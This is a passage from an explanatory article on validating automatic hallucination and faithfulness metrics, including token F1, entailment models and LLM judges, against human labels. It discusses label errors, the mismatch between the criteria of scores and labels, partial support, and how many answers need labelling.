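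The results vary widely between collections, which the averages don't show. On one set of chatbot replies, token F1 scored 86.4 and the entailment model 82.6, because the unfaithful replies shared far fewer words with the source. On PAWS, where many of the unfaithful sentences rearrange the source's words, token F1 scored 51.1, close to guessing, and the entailment model scored 86.4. A researcher who validated the scores on only one of these sets could therefore conclude that word overlap works well or that it barely works, depending on the set.

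The human labels were sometimes wrong too. The researchers reread 80 texts on which all three leading scores disagreed with the label, and found the label wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 texts, 10 labels were wrong. At that rate, a perfect checker would agree with about 90% of the labels.

LLM-AggreFact has since become the usual test for new checkers, and it concentrates on text written by language models. In Hobbs and Hinson's November 2026 scores, the best checkers are only about two points ahead of a MiniCheck model from 2024. Labelling errors may partly explain this small gain, since a checker loses points whenever it correctly rejects a claim that annotators accepted by mistake. Wrong labels could also change the order of the leading checkers, which are less than a point apart.

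### When the labels answer a different question

A score can also differ from human judgement because the two are based on different criteria. Valjakka and colleagues studied this with 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered every question, for a total of 900 answers.

The labels record whether each answer was factually correct. An annotator compared the answer with the reference and, where that wasn't enough, looked up specific claims elsewhere. An answer failed if it contradicted the reference or contained a false name, date or other checkable detail. True additions didn't count against it. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, founded in 1887" fails because the date is false. "I am not sure" passes because it asserts nothing false, although it doesn't answer the question.

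One annotator labelled all 900 answers and accepted 499 of them. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers, and the kappa between the two was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). The researchers did not resolve the disagreements and used the first annotator's labels throughout.

They then compared these labels with those from automatic methods often used to build hallucination tests. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The NLI model, a version of T5-11B, took the short reference as premise and the answer as hypothesis, with a threshold of 0.5. The researchers ran language model judges with three sets of instructions. The first told them to reject any claim that the reference did not support, without using outside knowledge. The second told them to reject only claims that contradicted the reference or were factually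 false. The third added rules for special cases to the second, with no consistent improvement. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B's 300 answers, 166 of which the annotator had accepted:

| Method | Kappa | Right answers wrongly rejected | Wrong answers wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cross-validated threshold | 0.35 | 25 | 68 |
| NLI, reference as premise | 0.05 | 155 | 1 |
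| GPT-5.4, told to check support | 0.31 | 110 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, told to check correctness | 0.78 | 20 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to check support | 0.71 | 27 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to check correctness | 0.76 | 17 | 18 |

Over all 900 answers, about three quarters of ROUGE-L's mistakes were wrong answers that it accepted. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, because even a right answer of a full sentence or more has little overlap with a short reference. At a threshold that low, a wrong answer can pass by sharing a word or two with the reference.

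The NLI check, by contrast, rejected 468 of the 499 right answers, and these made up almost 99% of its errors. Lowering the threshold didn't solve the problem. Even at the best threshold, 0.01, kappa was between 0.22 and 0.40, depending on which model had written the answers.

An entailment check that uses the reference as its premise rejects any answer that adds information to the reference. That rejection is correct as a test of entailment, but under the human labels such an answer is correct if the added information is true.

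GPT-5.4 behaved much like the NLI model when given the same criterion. It rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral 7B answers that the annotator had accepted. The new instructions raised its kappa on Mistral 7B's answers from 0.02 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed much less, apparently because it had applied the first instructions less literally.

The second set of instructions was also longer and included a decision tree, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short and a structured version of each criterion and tried all four on GPT-5-mini. These are the kappas over the 900 answers:

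| Criterion | Short instructions | With a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Support by the reference | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Kappa changed substantially with the criterion in either format. The decision tree had little effect on kappa under the correctness criterion and lowered it under the other.

A further experiment tested whether additions were causing the wrongful rejections. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had another model delete everything except the part that answered the question. People checked the shortened versions and discarded two. GPT-5-mini, told to check support, had rejected 73 of the remaining 138 originals, but it rejected only 32 of the shortened versions. Additions therefore caused more than half of these errors.

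Better instructions did not help every judge. All seven judges passed a test of six simple cases under the correctness instructions, but Llama 3 8B, with the same instructions, accepted 117 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers. Passing a few simple cases therefore does not show that a judge can apply a rule to real answers.

This doesn't show that entailment checks fail at testing faithfulness, because the premise was a reference answer of a few words and the target was truth in general. When the premise is an evidence passage and the target is support by that passage, a check should reject an unsupported addition even if it is true. Valjakka and colleagues make the same distinction and leave a comparison with human labels for support to later work. A validation study needs labels for the criterion its score was built to measure, whether that is truth or support. If King Haakon really opened the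 Halden Bridge, labels for truth would pass answer (d), and an entailment check that correctly rejected it as unsupported by the passage would be counted as wrong.

### Answers that are only partly supported

Annotators who judge support have to decide what to do with answers like (d), where the passage supports one part and not another. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from an earlier study, in which people had chosen between full, partial and no support. In one partly supported statement, the cited page confirms that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia but not that it lies off the coast of Tasmania. They tested seven scores on each pair of categories. The table shows AUC, multiplied by 100, for four of them:

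| Score | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, learned version | 85.3 | 78.7 | 62.6 |
| AlignScore | 91.0 | 81.4 | 70.5 |
| BERTScore | 91.9 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| AutoAIS | 92.7 | 82.3 | 74.2 |

All four scores separate full support from none fairly well, but do worse when partial support is involved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the best scores do not handle partial support well. How much that matters depends on the definition of faithful. Under the strict rule, a partly supported statement is as unfaithful as an unsupported one, so it doesn't matter if AutoAIS gives them similar scores. The middle column matters more, because it compares full with partial support. There, AutoAIS ranks a partly supported statement above a fully supported one, or ties them, often enough to lower its AUC to 82.3. A validation set containing only clear cases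 would have given an AUC of 92.7.

Which score is best also depends on the statistic used to compare them. AutoAIS had the highest ordinary correlation with the three levels of support, at 0.60, while the learned version of SummaC had the highest rank correlation, at 0.44. BARTScore, another similarity score, did best at putting the best citation at the top of a list. An evaluator should therefore choose the statistic that matches the planned use before looking at the results.

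Annotators may not apply the strict rule that every sentence must be supported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that have one human label for each whole summary. That label should follow the minimum of the sentence labels if annotators apply the strict rule, and the average if they go by a general impression.

The collections had no human labels for single sentences, so five language models labelled the sentences instead. In two of the collections, the average of the sentence labels correlated better with the human label than the minimum did for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models, and the differences were small. With labels from Qwen3-32B, the largest model, the correlations were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum on summaries from HaluEval, but 0.41 and 0.39 on summaries of CNN and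 Daily Mail articles.

Mistakes by the language models could also produce this pattern, because one wrongly rejected sentence changes the minimum much more than the average. To check, an annotator labelled 492 sentences by hand. The models' error rates were between about 10% and 29%. The researchers calculated that these rates were low enough for the comparison to remain valid, but the calculation relies on only 25 summaries from each collection.

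More direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models rejected at least one sentence. The annotator reviewed up to 25 of these from each collection and found that 61 of the 78 rejected sentences were unfaithful. Such summaries made up 2% of those labelled faithful in the CNN and Daily Mail collection, and 40% in a collection drawn from the rest of LLM-AggreFact.

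Labels like these can favor a lenient score. Suppose an answer makes nine supported claims and then adds the one about King Haakon, and the annotators call it faithful. A checker that uses the average matches their label, while a checker that uses the minimum detects the error and is marked wrong. This may be another reason why the average did better than the minimum when Laban and colleagues compared them on summaries. High agreement with whole-answer labels is also hard to interpret, because the score could be accurate or could merely be lenient about the same errors as the annotators.

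The remedy is to have people label each claim and then use a fixed rule to compute the label for the whole answer. Smaller units don't remove the problem completely. When Zhang, Feng and Zhou repeated the analysis with single sentences split into smaller claims, the average again matched the human labels better than the minimum did.

### How many answers to label

Human labels are expensive, so many studies collect only a few dozen. Levy and colleagues had two experts rate the faithfulness of 50 answers from 0 to 1, to check the RAGAS judge they used to compare RAG set-ups. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.96 with each other, and at 0.83 and 0.77 with the judge's scores. The 95% confidence interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.72 to 0.90, so the judge clearly agreed with people to a large extent on single answers.

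The main study, however, used the judge to compare 122 set-ups. Fifty answers is only about 0.4 answers per set-up, too few to show whether the judge ranks the set-ups as people would. Levy and colleagues call the sample underpowered for that purpose and use it only to check the judge on single answers.

Their other checks suggest that the caution was justified. They had two language model annotators compare answers from 12 of the set-ups in pairs, mostly pairs with similar RAGAS scores. The annotators called 79% of the comparisons a tie, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of -0.36 with the RAGAS ranking. With only 12 set-ups, the true correlation could be zero. Still, strong agreement on single answers doesn't guarantee that the scores can reliably detect small differences between systems.

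The number of unfaithful answers in the test set matters more than the total number of answers. In the example with 100 answers, the better checker caught 10 of 15 unfaithful ones, or 67%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 85%, which is too wide to distinguish a poor checker from a good one. If it had caught 100 of 150, the interval would run from about 59% to 74%. But when 85% of answers are faithful, an evaluator has to label about 1,000 answers to find 150 unfaithful ones.

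Evaluators can find errors with less labelling if they take extra answers from groups where errors are likely, such as those with low entailment scores. They then have to weight each group by its real share of all answers when computing the final error rates, or the checker will look better or worse than it is. Writing errors deliberately takes even less work, but the TRIVIA+ comparison showed that detectors find such errors much more easily than natural ones.

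### A validation of exact match, token F1 and entailment together

A study of all three scores needs two human labels for each answer, one for correctness and one for faithfulness.

| | Correctness label | Faithfulness label |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators see | question, reference answer, model answer, outside sources | question, evidence passage, model answer |
| They decide | whether the answer is true and gives what the question asks for | whether the passage supports each claim |
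| Scores to test | exact match, token F1 | entailment score |

Different people should supply the two labels, since someone who has just looked up King Haakon may find it hard to ignore what they learned when judging the passage. Neither group should see the automatic scores or the name of the model that wrote the answer. The faithfulness annotators should work from claims that a person has extracted or checked, so that none are left out. At least two annotators should label every answer, with a third to settle disagreements.

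The sample also has to include answers whose correctness and faithfulness labels differ. If every passage is accurate and contains the reference answer, nearly all correct answers will also be faithful. Token F1 might then agree well with the faithfulness labels, and an evaluator could mistake it for a measure of support. Some passages should therefore lack the answer or give a different one. A model that still answers "1932" from memory is then correct but unfaithful, and one that repeats an altered date from the passage is faithful but incorrect. If the scores work as intended, exact match and token F1 will agree with the correctness labels in these cases, and the entailment score will agree with the faithfulness labels.

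The answers should also vary in length and come from several current models. Length affects both people and judges. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers and on 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones. Results from one-line answers alone would be weak evidence about paragraphs. Refusals need their own label because none of the three scores gives a sensible result for them.

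Before scoring, the evaluator sets aside some of the questions to choose the thresholds for token F1 and entailment. All the answers to a question should stay in the same part. Otherwise, a threshold could look more accurate than it is because it was fitted to other answers to the same question. Confidence intervals should also come from resampling whole questions, as in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, because answers to the same question are not independent.

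For each score, the results should include the numbers of answers wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected, and either kappa or Matthews correlation. For token F1 and entailment, they should also include the AUC. If the evaluator also plans to rank systems, the study needs enough labelled answers from each system to rank them by human judgement alone. For example, two systems with human ratings of 80% and 85% need about 900 labelled answers each before that difference is likely to be distinguishable from chance.
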